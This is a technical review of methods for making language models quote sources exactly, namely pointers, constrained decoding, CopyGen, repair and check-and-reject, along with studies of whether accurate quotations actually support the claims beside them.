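| HELMET, summaries | 41.3 | 44.0 | 39.2 | 31.0 |

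The gains at 128,000 tokens are impressive because the training inputs had at most about 10,000. Two further versions of the Qwen model each leave out one part of the method. Without the reward for evidence, the average score on the researchers' own tasks fell from 71.3 to 65.5. Without constrained decoding, the average fell only to 69.4, but the score for looking up a value after a math problem dropped from 92.8 to 72.1. The score for questions that combine several documents rose from 62.2 to 70.2, perhaps because free wording suits them better.

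None of these tests measures whether quotations in a finished answer are exact. The training examples put copied passages only in the reasoning. The model writes its final answer without the constraint, so it can still miscopy a passage it has just recalled correctly. During recall, it can also copy from its own earlier reasoning, including any mistakes there. With inputs of 96,000 tokens or more, the Llama version used the recall function less often, and its accuracy fell sharply.

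### No guarantee for the next quotation

Training can make the correct token far more likely, but the formula that converts scores into probabilities never gives a wrong token a probability of exactly zero. Always choosing the most likely token can still produce a misquotation, because an unusual clause or a near-duplicate can make a wrong token the most likely.

Some errors remain after fine-tuning or filtering answers by confidence. Ministral-8B, fine-tuned on exact contract spans, got two of 141 outputs wrong. GopherCite declined questions when its answers scored below a reward threshold, but about one in ten of the factual answers it did give was implausible or unsupported.

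## Using software to guarantee the quoted text

Since training can't rule out a wrong token, some systems rely less on the model to produce the quotation. Software can insert the quoted text directly, restrict the tokens the model may choose, correct a quotation afterwards, or reject one that doesn't match. All four designs work from the stored text of the document, so none of them can detect mistakes made when the file was converted.

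Suppose section 5.3 of the imaginary manual contains the standby rule, which sets a limit of 2.5 bar. A user asks when the operator may restart the main pump, and a model quoting in the ordinary way would mistakenly write "5.3 bar".

### Pointers

A model doesn't have to write a quotation if it can name the place where the words are. The input is a document and a question, and the output is an answer with passages that ordinary code has inserted:

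1. Software divides the document into sentences or paragraphs and gives each one an identifier.
2. The model reads the labeled text and writes an answer, putting an identifier wherever a quotation belongs.
3. Code looks up each identifier and inserts the stored text. If an identifier doesn't exist, the code rejects it.

For the pump question, the model might write "The pressure has to fall first [4.3-1]", and the code would add the full sentence with "3.5 bar". The model never writes the figure, so it can't miscopy it. But if the model writes "[5.3-1]" by mistake, the code will add an exact copy of the standby rule instead.

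In 2024, Matt Yeung of Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a version of this called deterministic quoting. Each paragraph-sized chunk of the source gets a unique title. The prompt asks the model to reproduce both the title and the passage, but the software discards the model's copy of the passage and uses the title to display the original in a blue box.

Invetech compared this design with an ordinary retrieval system on 60 private test cases, using ChatGPT 4. All the text in the boxes was verbatim, because the design guarantees it. The quotation was relevant in 92% of cases, compared with 90% for the ordinary system, a difference of about one case. False statements appeared outside the boxes in 2% of cases, compared with 12% for the ordinary system, or about one case compared with seven. This reduction is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that the design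 improves the rest of the answer.

A title alone can be an ambiguous identifier, because two documents may both have a section called "Introduction", and a collection may contain several revisions of the same document. Numbers are simpler, and *LongCite* has models cite numbered sentences. But if a model writes 421 instead of 412, it still points to a real sentence. Random codes are safer because most possible codes are unused. If software gives 5,000 sentences random four-character codes made of letters and digits, it uses only about 0.3% of the possible codes, so a randomly miscopied code will almost always match nothing.

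*LongCite* (2024) also shows that small models can learn to point to source sentences. Its two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, write an answer and its sentence-level citations in a single pass. Training them on answers with citations reduced hallucinations and led them to use the whole document more evenly.

### Pointers in a commercial product

Simon Willison, a software developer, points out that deterministic quoting requires sophisticated prompts and complex code, and that a feature of Anthropic's API (which lets other programs use its Claude models) now handles the difficult parts. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, the software extracts the text of a PDF and splits it into sentences. Claude can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. It writes each citation in a standard internal format, which software converts into the quoted text and its location.

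For a plain text file, the location is a range of characters. If the file begins "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the first 20 characters are the first sentence and the space after it. For a PDF, the location is a range of pages. Developers can also divide a document into blocks themselves, which the software won't split further. This is useful for contracts, because an automatic splitter might break a clause at an abbreviation such as "Sec." and separate a rule from its exception.

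In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic wrote that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". That guarantee covers the citations Claude gives, but Claude may leave some out. Anthropic warns developers who extract data from documents that the API doesn't guarantee a citation for every value, and that a prompt asking for only JSON may produce few citations or none. Claude also can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text.

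The guarantee doesn't cover the sentences around the citations. When Claude puts words in quotation marks in its own prose, it generates them token by token, like any other model.

### Verbatim pipelines

A system can also separate choosing the evidence from writing the answer. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes such a pipeline, built for a competition on answering questions about hospital records. One step marks the relevant sentences in the record. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and code fills it with the marked sentences.

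The quoted sentences are exact, but the pipeline is much less reliable at selecting them. On the competition's test set, annotators considered 48.1% of the sentences it cited essential, and it found 56.8% of all the essential sentences.

The template can also mislead. One sample answer begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and lists three sentences from the record. The first describes a ruptured aneurysm, which is a reason for surgery, but the third reports that the wound is healing well, which doesn't explain why the repair was performed.

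The competition limited answers to 75 words, so a language model shortened the longer ones after the code had filled them in. In the sample answer, the model reworded the second sentence and replaced the third with "See also" and a sentence number. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that such answers were no longer purely verbatim. The code can guarantee the quoted text only if no model can edit the answer after the text is inserted.

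The same group later applied its method to research papers in *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), which compared the passages several programs selected with those human researchers chose. The best program, a small classifier with 150 million parameters, had a word-level F1 of 53.6, and the best large language model scored 48.7. Choosing a passage is clearly harder than copying it, although disagreement about where a useful passage begins and ends may account for part of the gap between the programs and the researchers.

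The guarantee also depends on the converter. According to KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, the group's current software processes documents with Docling before extracting passages. Docling lost most of the authors' emphasis in the test with policy documents, so a passage can be verbatim but lack the highlighting or red text that the author gave it.

The clearest measurement of what pointers can and can't fix comes from bibliographies. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 104 vague references, such as a surname and a topic, and had it find the papers in a database. In one version, the model wrote out each record itself. In the other, it passed on only the record's key, and software copied the record into a file. Szeider ran the test three times and averaged the results:

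| Result | Model writes the record | Software copies the record |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect record | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Missing details, such as page numbers | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Wrong paper | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Copying the record eliminated the missing details but did not fix cases where the paper itself was wrong. Many of the references were ambiguous, and a person could have clarified some of them by answering a question from the model.

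### Constrained decoding

With constrained decoding, which GopherCite and RecaLLM use, the model still writes the quotation. The input is the source and the model's token scores, and the output is a quotation that the software has controlled at every step:

1. When the model opens a quotation, the software allows it to start anywhere in the cited text.
2. After each token, the software finds every place in that text where the quotation so far occurs, and lists the tokens that come next.
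3. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero, except for the mark that closes the quotation.

Suppose the model may quote from anywhere in the manual and has copied a rule as far as "falls below". The main and standby rules are identical up to this point, so the software allows only "3" or "2" next, and the model cannot write the mistaken "5". If the model has already named section 4.3, the software can also exclude the standby rule, leaving only "3".

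The result is always an unbroken passage of the source, but it may still be a bad quotation. The model could start mid-sentence and quote "restart the pump until the pressure falls below 3.5 bar", leaving out the "shall not" before it.

FullCite, a system built by Yeginbergen and colleagues, has a constrained version that uses a finite-state automaton, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and follows rules for moving between them. FullCite's states are writing a claim, naming a document and quoting from it. While the model is quoting, the automaton allows only text from the named document. If the model breaks the format or reaches a dead end, the system restarts the answer, up to three times. If every attempt fails, it replies that it can't answer from the documents provided.

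A model can reach a dead end when two passages begin almost identically. In the paper's example, a document has the heading "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments", followed a few lines later by a sentence that begins "Inclusive and culturally responsible learning environments affirm". The model quoted the sentence but wrote "responsive". Yeginbergen and colleagues explain that the constrained version would have rejected the word and started over. A looser constraint, which allows any continuation found in the document, would have accepted "responsive" because it is in the heading. The model then could not have finished the sentence.

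The constrained version declined to answer 56.6% of the questions from ASQA (a general-knowledge dataset), 17.6% of those from ExpertQA (which covers 32 fields), and 5.0% of those from BioASQ. With instructions alone, the models declined at most 0.2% of the questions in any of the three datasets. Declining to answer is better than inventing evidence, but a system that declines half the questions is of limited use.

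### CopyGen and the source margin

FullCite's format marks exactly where each quotation begins and ends. CopyGen, the add-on that Zhang and colleagues present in *When Copying Is Hard*, has to work this out while the model is writing. It adds three small trained networks to a language model, which itself stays unchanged:

1. **When to copy.** The software finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If the run has at least five tokens, the first network decides whether to start copying.
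2. **How far to copy.** The second network proposes a length. When Qwen3-8B copied from scientific papers, the median proposal was 197 tokens.
3. **When to stop.** The language model scores the proposed passage token by token, with a correction from the third network, and the software keeps everything before the first token that fails. In the same test, the median accepted length was 140 tokens.

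The last step depends on the source margin, which compares the source's next token with its strongest competitor:

source margin = score of the source's next token − highest score of any other token

The margin is positive when the model scores the next source token above every alternative, and negative when another token scores higher. Zhang and colleagues found that most correctly copied tokens have large positive margins, while errors cluster near zero. When a model substitutes a wrong word, the correct token usually scores slightly below it. When a model copies past the end of a passage, the next source token often scores slightly above the alternatives.

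The third network adds a correction, b, of between −8 and 8, and the software accepts a token if

source margin + b > 0

Suppose the "3" in "3.5 bar" scores 11.8 and the mistaken "5" scores 12.0. The margin is −0.2, so the unmodified model would write "5". A correction of 1.5 raises the margin to 1.3, and the software accepts "3". At the end of the sentence, where the quotation should stop, the next source token has a margin of 0.3. A correction of −1.5 lowers it to −1.2, and copying stops.

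These two errors need opposite corrections, so a fixed rule can't handle both. Adding 1 to every margin raised Qwen3-8B's average exact match on contracts, papers and code only from 57.97% to 59.45%. The trained correction, which also uses the model's internal state, raised it to 72.87%. In a separate test, all three models scored about the same with uncorrected CopyGen as without CopyGen.

CopyGen raised exact match from 51.9% to 70.3%, averaged over three small models and four tasks. It also made the models about 15 times as fast, because the software can output a whole accepted passage at once. The table compares CopyGen with two rigid rules. One allows only tokens that continue the source, in the style of an earlier method called PICARD. The other, Longest-Copy, is the longest-match rule from the discussion of contract errors.

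| Method | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 13.71% | 62.30% | 76.86% | 54.53% | 51.85% |
| PICARD-style rule | 0.00% | 62.53% | 89.37% | 54.53% | 51.61% |
| Longest-Copy | 0.00% | 12.41% | 92.87% | 0.00% | 26.32% |
| CopyGen | 23.64% | 86.44% | 82.68% | 88.40% | 70.29% |

Both rigid rules scored lower on average than the unmodified models, mainly because they start or stop copying in the wrong place. The PICARD-style rule failed completely on contracts because JSON requires escaped line breaks, which the rule blocks because they aren't in the source. On the other three tasks, it averaged 68.8%, compared with 64.6% for the unmodified models. A rigid rule can therefore work well if the output format doesn't alter the text and something else determines where the quotation ends.

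CopyGen doesn't guarantee an exact quotation. It can fail to start copying or stop too early, and the model then generates text as usual and can write any token. Even with CopyGen, more than three quarters of the contract outputs were wrong. Combining it with fine-tuning raised the average from 91.3% to 95.2%, but most of this gain came from random strings, and the fine-tuned models' contract scores hardly changed.

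### Repair

Repair lets the model write freely and corrects the quotation afterwards. The input is the model's quotation and the document it cites, and the output is the closest passage in that document:

1. If the quotation matches the source exactly, the software leaves it alone.
2. Otherwise, the software looks for the most similar passage.
3. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, that passage replaces the quotation. If not, the repair fails.

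Yeginbergen and colleagues use Jaccard similarity with a threshold of 0.7, which gave the best results of those they tried. In the example from the education document, this version restores "responsible", so the user doesn't lose the whole answer because of a one-word error.

The mistaken "5.3 bar" quotation shares 15 of 17 distinct words with the correct pump rule, a similarity of 0.88. Its similarity to the standby rule is also 0.88, because "5.3" matches neither "3.5" nor "2.5". If the software searches the whole manual, the two rules tie, and it could insert either one. The software needs the section number or a person's decision to choose correctly.

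The table shows FullCite's evidence scores, which measure how much the quotations overlap with passages marked as evidence. A higher score means better evidence, not more exact copying.

| Dataset and model | Instructions only | Constrained decoding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen3-8B | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| ASQA, Gemma-3-12B | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
| BioASQ, Qwen3-8B | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
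| BioASQ, Gemma-3-12B | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen3-8B | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| ExpertQA, Gemma-3-12B | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

Repair raised five of the six scores, but Gemma's score on BioASQ fell by about eight points. All six scores were higher than with constrained decoding, though one was higher by only 0.14 points. Qwen's evidence score on BioASQ rose, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 58.08 to 49.25.

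Part of the rise from 12.80 to 61.87 probably comes from making the models cite at all, because FullCite also retries answers that lack valid citations. Correcting a word or two can't explain a rise that large. On ASQA, the citation rate was 17.0% with instructions alone and 49.3% with repair. The repair version also declined to answer 41.7% of the ASQA questions.

The main danger is that repair can turn a fabricated quotation into a real but irrelevant one. Suppose the model claims that the water level controls the restart and invents this rule:

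> The operator shall not restart the pump until the level falls below 3.5 meters, except under section 7.2.

The manual has no such rule, but the invented sentence has a similarity of 0.78 to the pressure rule, so the software replaces it with the text of that rule. The false claim about the water level now has a genuine quotation beside it. An exact search would have caught the invented sentence before the replacement, but it would find no error afterwards.

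Repair can also make an answer contradict its own evidence. If the model omits "not" from a quotation and tells the user to restart the pump, the software restores the "not" but leaves the advice unchanged, though an attentive reader could notice the contradiction.

FullCite's scores don't show how often either problem occurs. With Qwen, the similarity in meaning between claims and their quotations fell on all three datasets after repair, including from 64.61 to 56.82 on ExpertQA. With Gemma, it rose on two and hardly changed on the third. A careful system would keep the original quotation, show what it changed, and check again whether the new quotation supports the claim. When the closest passages tie, or differ from the quotation in a number or a negation, it should leave the quotation unchanged and ask a person to decide.

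### Check and reject

The simplest design searches the cited passage for the exact quotation, then outputs the quotation if it finds a match and nothing if it doesn't. The software doesn't change any words, so it can't attach a claim to a passage that the model didn't quote.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to check public claims against short passages of evidence. Two models propose quotations for or against a claim. Code searches for each quotation in the cited passage and discards any it can't find. A separate auditor model then judges what the remaining quotations establish.

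A quotation must appear in the passage as one unbroken run of at least two words and eight characters. The search ignores differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. The prompt forbids ellipses, and models must submit separate stretches of text as separate quotations. The system drops any finding that has no valid quotation left.

This rule would reject "5.3 bar", but it would also reject an otherwise correct copy of the pump sentence that capitalized "Section" in "Section 7.2", because the search is case-sensitive. It would accept an exact copy of the standby rule credited to section 5.3.

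A quotation can also pass the search and be irrelevant. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of a claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the passages, written for an unrelated story, mentioned "A prank website called React 365". Both proposing models quoted it as evidence against the claim, the code found the words, and the auditor accepted them. The system declared the claim refuted, although the passage shared only the number with it. With a larger model as auditor, the system rejected the same quotation.

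The number of quotations lost to rejection depends on how often a model misquotes. In the clinical study, rejection would have removed no quotations from Claude Opus 5 in the main run but a third of those from GPT-4.1 mini. If the system drops a quotation but keeps the claim, the reader sees an unsupported statement and may not know that its evidence failed a check. The system should mark such claims or drop them too.

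Retrying can recover some of the losses. If each attempt fails with probability f, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability

f^k

The same question tends to fail repeatedly, so retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With a 30% failure rate, four independent attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. FullCite's constrained version makes up to four attempts and still declined 56.6% of the ASQA questions. Independent attempts would each have to fail about 87% of the time to produce that result. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some of the documents contain no explicit evidence to quote, in which case more attempts won't help.

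FullCite also raises the temperature by 0.5 after each failure, from 0.7 to as much as 2.2. This makes the model more likely to try a different answer, but also more likely to miscopy a word if nothing constrains it. Suppose a correct token has a source margin of 5 over a single competitor. If unlikely tokens aren't filtered out first, the model would choose the wrong token about once in 1,300 times at a temperature of 0.7, and about once in 11 at 2.2. When the failure is a misquotation, it may be better to keep the temperature low and ask again for only that quotation.

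### Choosing a design

| | Pointers | Constrained decoding | Repair | Check and reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The quotation is stored text | With a strict constraint, the quotation is an unbroken passage of stored text | A repaired quotation is stored text | Every quotation that remains has passed the search |
| Access to the model's internals | None | Token scores at every step; CopyGen also needs internal states | None | None |
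| Wrong passage | The model gives the wrong identifier | The model follows a similar clause | The closest match is another rule | An exact copy of another rule passes |
| Cut context | The next sentence may contain the exception | The model may start or stop in mid-sentence | The replacement may omit a condition | A fragment passes |
| Bad conversion | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
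| Unmarked paraphrase outside the quotation | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

For contracts and standards, pointers to whole clauses are usually the best choice. They work with any model that can follow the format, and they prevent the model from dropping "not" or an exception within the clause. However, a reader may have to search a whole paragraph for the relevant words. Highlighting those words in the inserted clause would help without removing any text.

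Constrained decoding suits developers who run their own models and need shorter quotations. Check and reject is easy to add to an existing system and works well with models that rarely misquote. Repair is most useful for suggesting corrections to a person, because automatic replacement can hide the sign that something was wrong.

A system can combine these designs. For example, it could insert clauses by pointer and then run an exact search on anything the model has put in quotation marks in its own prose. Neither step would check an unquoted paraphrase beside the exact rule, such as "the manual allows a restart below 3.5 bar". A reader may trust the paraphrase because the quotation next to it is genuine, even though the model wrote the paraphrase without any constraint.

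## Accurate quotations that do not support the claim

A system that guarantees every quoted word can still mislead a reader, because the guarantee doesn't cover the claim beside the quotation. The imaginary manual can illustrate five common problems:

| Problem | Passage in the manual | What the model quotes | What the model claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception omitted | The operator shall not restart the pump until the pressure falls below 3.5 bar, except under section 7.2. | Everything before the comma | The operator may never restart the pump above 3.5 bar. |
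| Half the claim covered | The operator shall record each restart in the log. | The whole sentence | The operator must log each restart and have a supervisor sign the entry. |
| "May" becomes "must" | The operator may open the drain valve before a restart. | The whole sentence | The operator must open the drain valve before a restart. |
| Scope widened | The operator shall inspect feedwater pumps every 500 hours. | The whole sentence | Every pump needs an inspection every 500 hours. |
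| Rejected passage | Some operators believe that a restart at 5 bar is safe. Tests show that it is not. | "a restart at 5 bar is safe" | The operator can safely restart the pump at 5 bar. |

An exact search finds all five quotations in the source text. In the first example, the model cuts off the exception, but a retrieval system can cause the same omission by splitting a provision in two.

In a well-known medical case, a quotation was used without a key condition to support a broader claim. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short 1980 letter stating that "the development of addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction". The quoted words omit the start of the sentence, which refers to the use of narcotics in hospitals. More than 1,700 works have cited the letter, often as evidence that opioids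 are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients.

Models tend to make similar mistakes about scope. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six open-weight models true statements about the wrong year, place or subject, which often led to wrong answers when the models had no other information. Adding the right passage removed most of the errors, so better retrieval should help.

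To avoid quoting a rejected view, a model has to recognize a passage's role in the document. A court judgment, for example, may set out the losing side's argument at length. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the citations in court judgments and explained how the judge had used each one. Annotators accepted about 80% of the explanations. The rest include every kind of mistake about a citation's role, so the error rate for rejected arguments alone is unknown.

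### How often the quotations supported clinical claims

In their clinical study, Zhang and colleagues also measured whether accurate quotations supported the claims they were attached to. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read each claim with the question and the claim's accurate quotations, then rated the claim as fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. Its instructions prohibited outside knowledge and told it to choose the less favorable verdict if it truly couldn't decide. Each final verdict was the majority of three attempts.

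The table gives shares of all the claims a model made. For the last column, the researchers searched for evidence that the model had left out.

| Model | Has an accurate quotation | At least partially supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
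| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 attached accurate quotations to almost the same share of their claims, but GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported its claims twice as often. Ranking the models only by how accurately they quote would not have shown this difference.

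Quotations that had nothing to do with the claim were rare. The fourteen models made 7,049 claims with accurate quotations. The judge found 3,027 of these partially supported, 118 unsupported and only two contradicted. Zhang and colleagues sorted the partially supported and unsupported claims into four categories:

- In 2,725 cases (87%), the claim added something that the quotation didn't mention. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose.
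- In 293 cases, the claim made a recommendation stronger or more certain, as when "may" becomes "must".
- In 115 cases, the claim widened the group of people to whom the statement applied.
- In 12 cases, the claim turned an association into a cause.

The last three categories together affected about 6% of the claims with accurate quotations. They may be harder for a reader to notice than a missing detail, because the quotation does address the point.

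The judge was given the quotation without the surrounding text, so it could not detect an omitted exception or a rejected passage. It would probably rate the first claim in the manual table as fully supported. The support rates therefore measure whether the quoted words alone support the claim, not whether they represent the guideline fairly.

The judge agreed well with the study's two human annotators on 70 cases, as the earlier kappa values showed. It disagreed with one annotator on six cases and with the other on eight, and each time it rated the claim as less well supported than the annotator did. Of the 30 claims it rated "partially supported", the annotators considered four or five fully supported. If the same proportion held for Claude Opus 5, its rate would rise from 37.1% to roughly 46%.

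Other judges gave different rates but found a similar gap between the two models. Among claims with an accurate quotation, Grok 4.3 rated 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported. GPT-5 mini rated 38.9% and 76.3% as fully supported.

### Whether strict scoring penalizes detail

One objection to these scores is that a detailed claim has more ways to fail. If a claim makes m separate points, and the quotations support each point independently with probability s, the chance of full support is

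s^m

With s = 0.9, a claim with one point has a 90% chance of full support and a claim with six points has a 53% chance. A model could raise its score by writing vaguer claims, which would be less useful to a doctor.

Longer claims did score lower:

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

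Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long claims. About half of its claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. But length explains only a small part of the gap in support. With GPT-5.4's mix of short and long claims, Claude Opus 5 would have had full support for about 45% of its quoted claims instead of 37.8%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

The search for missing evidence strengthens the objection. For each partially supported claim with an added detail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried to copy out passages that supported the whole claim from the guideline sections the answering model had read. It found them for 316 of 345 such claims by Claude Opus 5, which raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Most of the extra details therefore came from guideline text that the model had read but not quoted.

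However, a reader who has only the answer can't tell whether a detail came from the guideline or was invented. The low score is a poor measure of how much of the answer is true, though it fairly reflects how much the reader can check on the spot. The 85.1% may also be too high, because the same model judged the claims and ran the search, and the software then rechecked only the wording of the passages the model found. Of the 98 claims still without full support, 54 overstated their quotations, and the search did not cover those.

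### Right answers with the wrong passage

A model can also answer correctly but point to a passage that doesn't contain the answer. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which averaged 40.6 pages. Each of 20 models received images of the pages and had to answer the question and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. To identify the essential evidence, the researchers hid one element at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer.

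Their main measure, strict attributed accuracy, is the share of questions for which a model gets both the answer and the evidence right. The answer counts as right if a judge model scores it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence counts as right if the judge scores its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the boxes match at least 60% of the essential elements.

| Model | Answer score (out of 100) | Strict attributed accuracy |
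|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest answer score in the study but fell 17 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro when evidence was also scored. The answer score is an average of marks, not a share of correct answers, so the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores doesn't mean that 28% of its answers were right with the wrong evidence. Ma and colleagues attributed 34.8% to 51.7% of failures, depending on the model, to a wrong page or wrong element, and at most 5.0% to a badly drawn box. GPT-5.4 failed on 41% of the questions, so if its failures follow this pattern, it gave the right answer with the wrong evidence on about 14% to 21% of all questions.

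Many models sometimes didn't even find the right page. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* reports that the Gemini 3 models found it in more than 87% of cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in just under 58%.

The weakest results may partly reflect models' trouble with coordinates. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes enclosed blank space or only part of the evidence. A model that quotes words doesn't need coordinates, so *CiteVQA* doesn't measure how often a text quotation will come from the wrong passage. Its results apply more directly to pointer systems, which would turn each wrong box into an exact but irrelevant quotation.

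### Whether models notice a distorted claim

If a model distorts a source, another model might catch the distortion. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied court filings) defined nine types of citation error. They tested eight models on 1,453 examples, each pairing a sentence containing a citation with a passage from the cited source. In 949 of them the citation was incorrect, mostly because someone had deliberately altered a correct sentence. The models were given the definitions and had to label each example with one of the nine errors or "correct".

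The table shows some of the F1 scores with reasoning turned on, where 1 is perfect.

| Category | Number of pairs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence: nothing in the passage supports the claim | 431 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Correct | 504 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Numeric error | 85 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Over-generalization: the claim is broader than the finding | 74 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Over-specific: the claim is narrower than the finding | 61 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
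| Partial evidence: the passage supports only part of the claim | 25 | 0.19 to 0.43 |

When Liu and colleagues combined the nine errors into a single "incorrect" category, the models averaged 96.5% accuracy. This is weak evidence that they notice subtle distortions, because nearly half of the incorrect pairs had no supporting evidence and were easy to reject. A model with that accuracy makes about 51 mistakes. If all of them were subtle distortions that the model accepted as correct, it would have missed almost a third of the 160 pairs in the last three rows.

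But a low score in one of those rows doesn't prove that a model missed the error, since the model may have rejected the claim under another label. The published figures also conflict. A model that scores at most 0.86 on correct citations can't average more than 0.93 over the two combined categories, yet the paper reports averages of up to 0.97.

While reasoning, some models corrected an odd phrase or a wrong name before judging the citation, so they missed the error. This resembles the habit of correcting misspellings while copying. The taxonomy has no separate category for a dropped exception, a "may" that becomes "must", or a passage that the source rejects, so the test does not show how well models detect those.

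People also find these distinctions difficult and make the same errors. Liu and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.63 on one batch of 49 pairs. The researchers also cite a review of medical journals which estimated that 11.9% of references had a major error of support. They give another example in which a paper claimed that published studies recommended holding three focus groups, though one of those studies had only counted how many groups other researchers held. That study's team later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had presented its description as a recommendation.

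### Whether quotations help people check

An exact quotation helps a reader find the passage behind a claim, but not judge whether the passage supports the claim. Fang and colleagues surveyed 203 researchers who review papers about AI and human-computer interaction. When asked about difficulties in verifying citations, 87.7% said they lacked time and 63.1% said they had trouble finding the exact statement in the source. When asked what tools they wanted, 35.5% asked for help locating the passage and 18.7% for help checking whether the claim reflects it faithfully. The answers are self-reported, and fewer than 5% of the people invited took part.

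In interviews with 12 other reviewers, the researchers found that people look up the citations behind claims they consider important but often skip those behind background claims. An error in a routine-looking claim is therefore likely to go unnoticed.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge whether answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals were correct. They made about 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs chosen by a word search, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer.

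| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. The explanations led people to accept almost all the answers, 30% of which were wrong. The averages imply that people caught only about 40% of the errors with the explanations, compared with about 74% with the full article and 81% with the paragraphs.

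Source text therefore seems to be a better aid than a model's commentary. The paragraphs worked less well for answers that combined several facts. People with the full article were somewhat more accurate on those, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A search program chose the paragraphs, so the experiment didn't test passages that a model selects to support its own claim, which could be more persuasive.

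Many people don't look at the evidence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references, yet remained satisfied with the answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that citations increased trust even when they were random, and that trust was lower when participants checked the citations.

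In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various signs of reliability. Source information slightly changed their first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Someone reading a contract analysis usually doesn't get that feedback.

Citation design also affects how well people correct errors. In a lab study in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), people using citations that unfold in steps to show excerpts from the source corrected AI-written claims considerably better than people using a chat tool for papers, with similar effort. None of these experiments gave readers exact quotations that do not fully support the claim, so how often people notice this problem remains unknown.

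### What software can decide

Checking that a quotation matches its source and checking that it supports the claim require separate tests, and only the first is reliable enough to leave to software alone. The result of an automatic support check depends heavily on the checker. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same answers, and the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were fine but not on which to flag.

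Some models that check whether a source supports a claim are far stricter than others. On 208 human-labeled pairs of claims and sources, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but rejected 92% of the unsupported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small specialized model, accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones.

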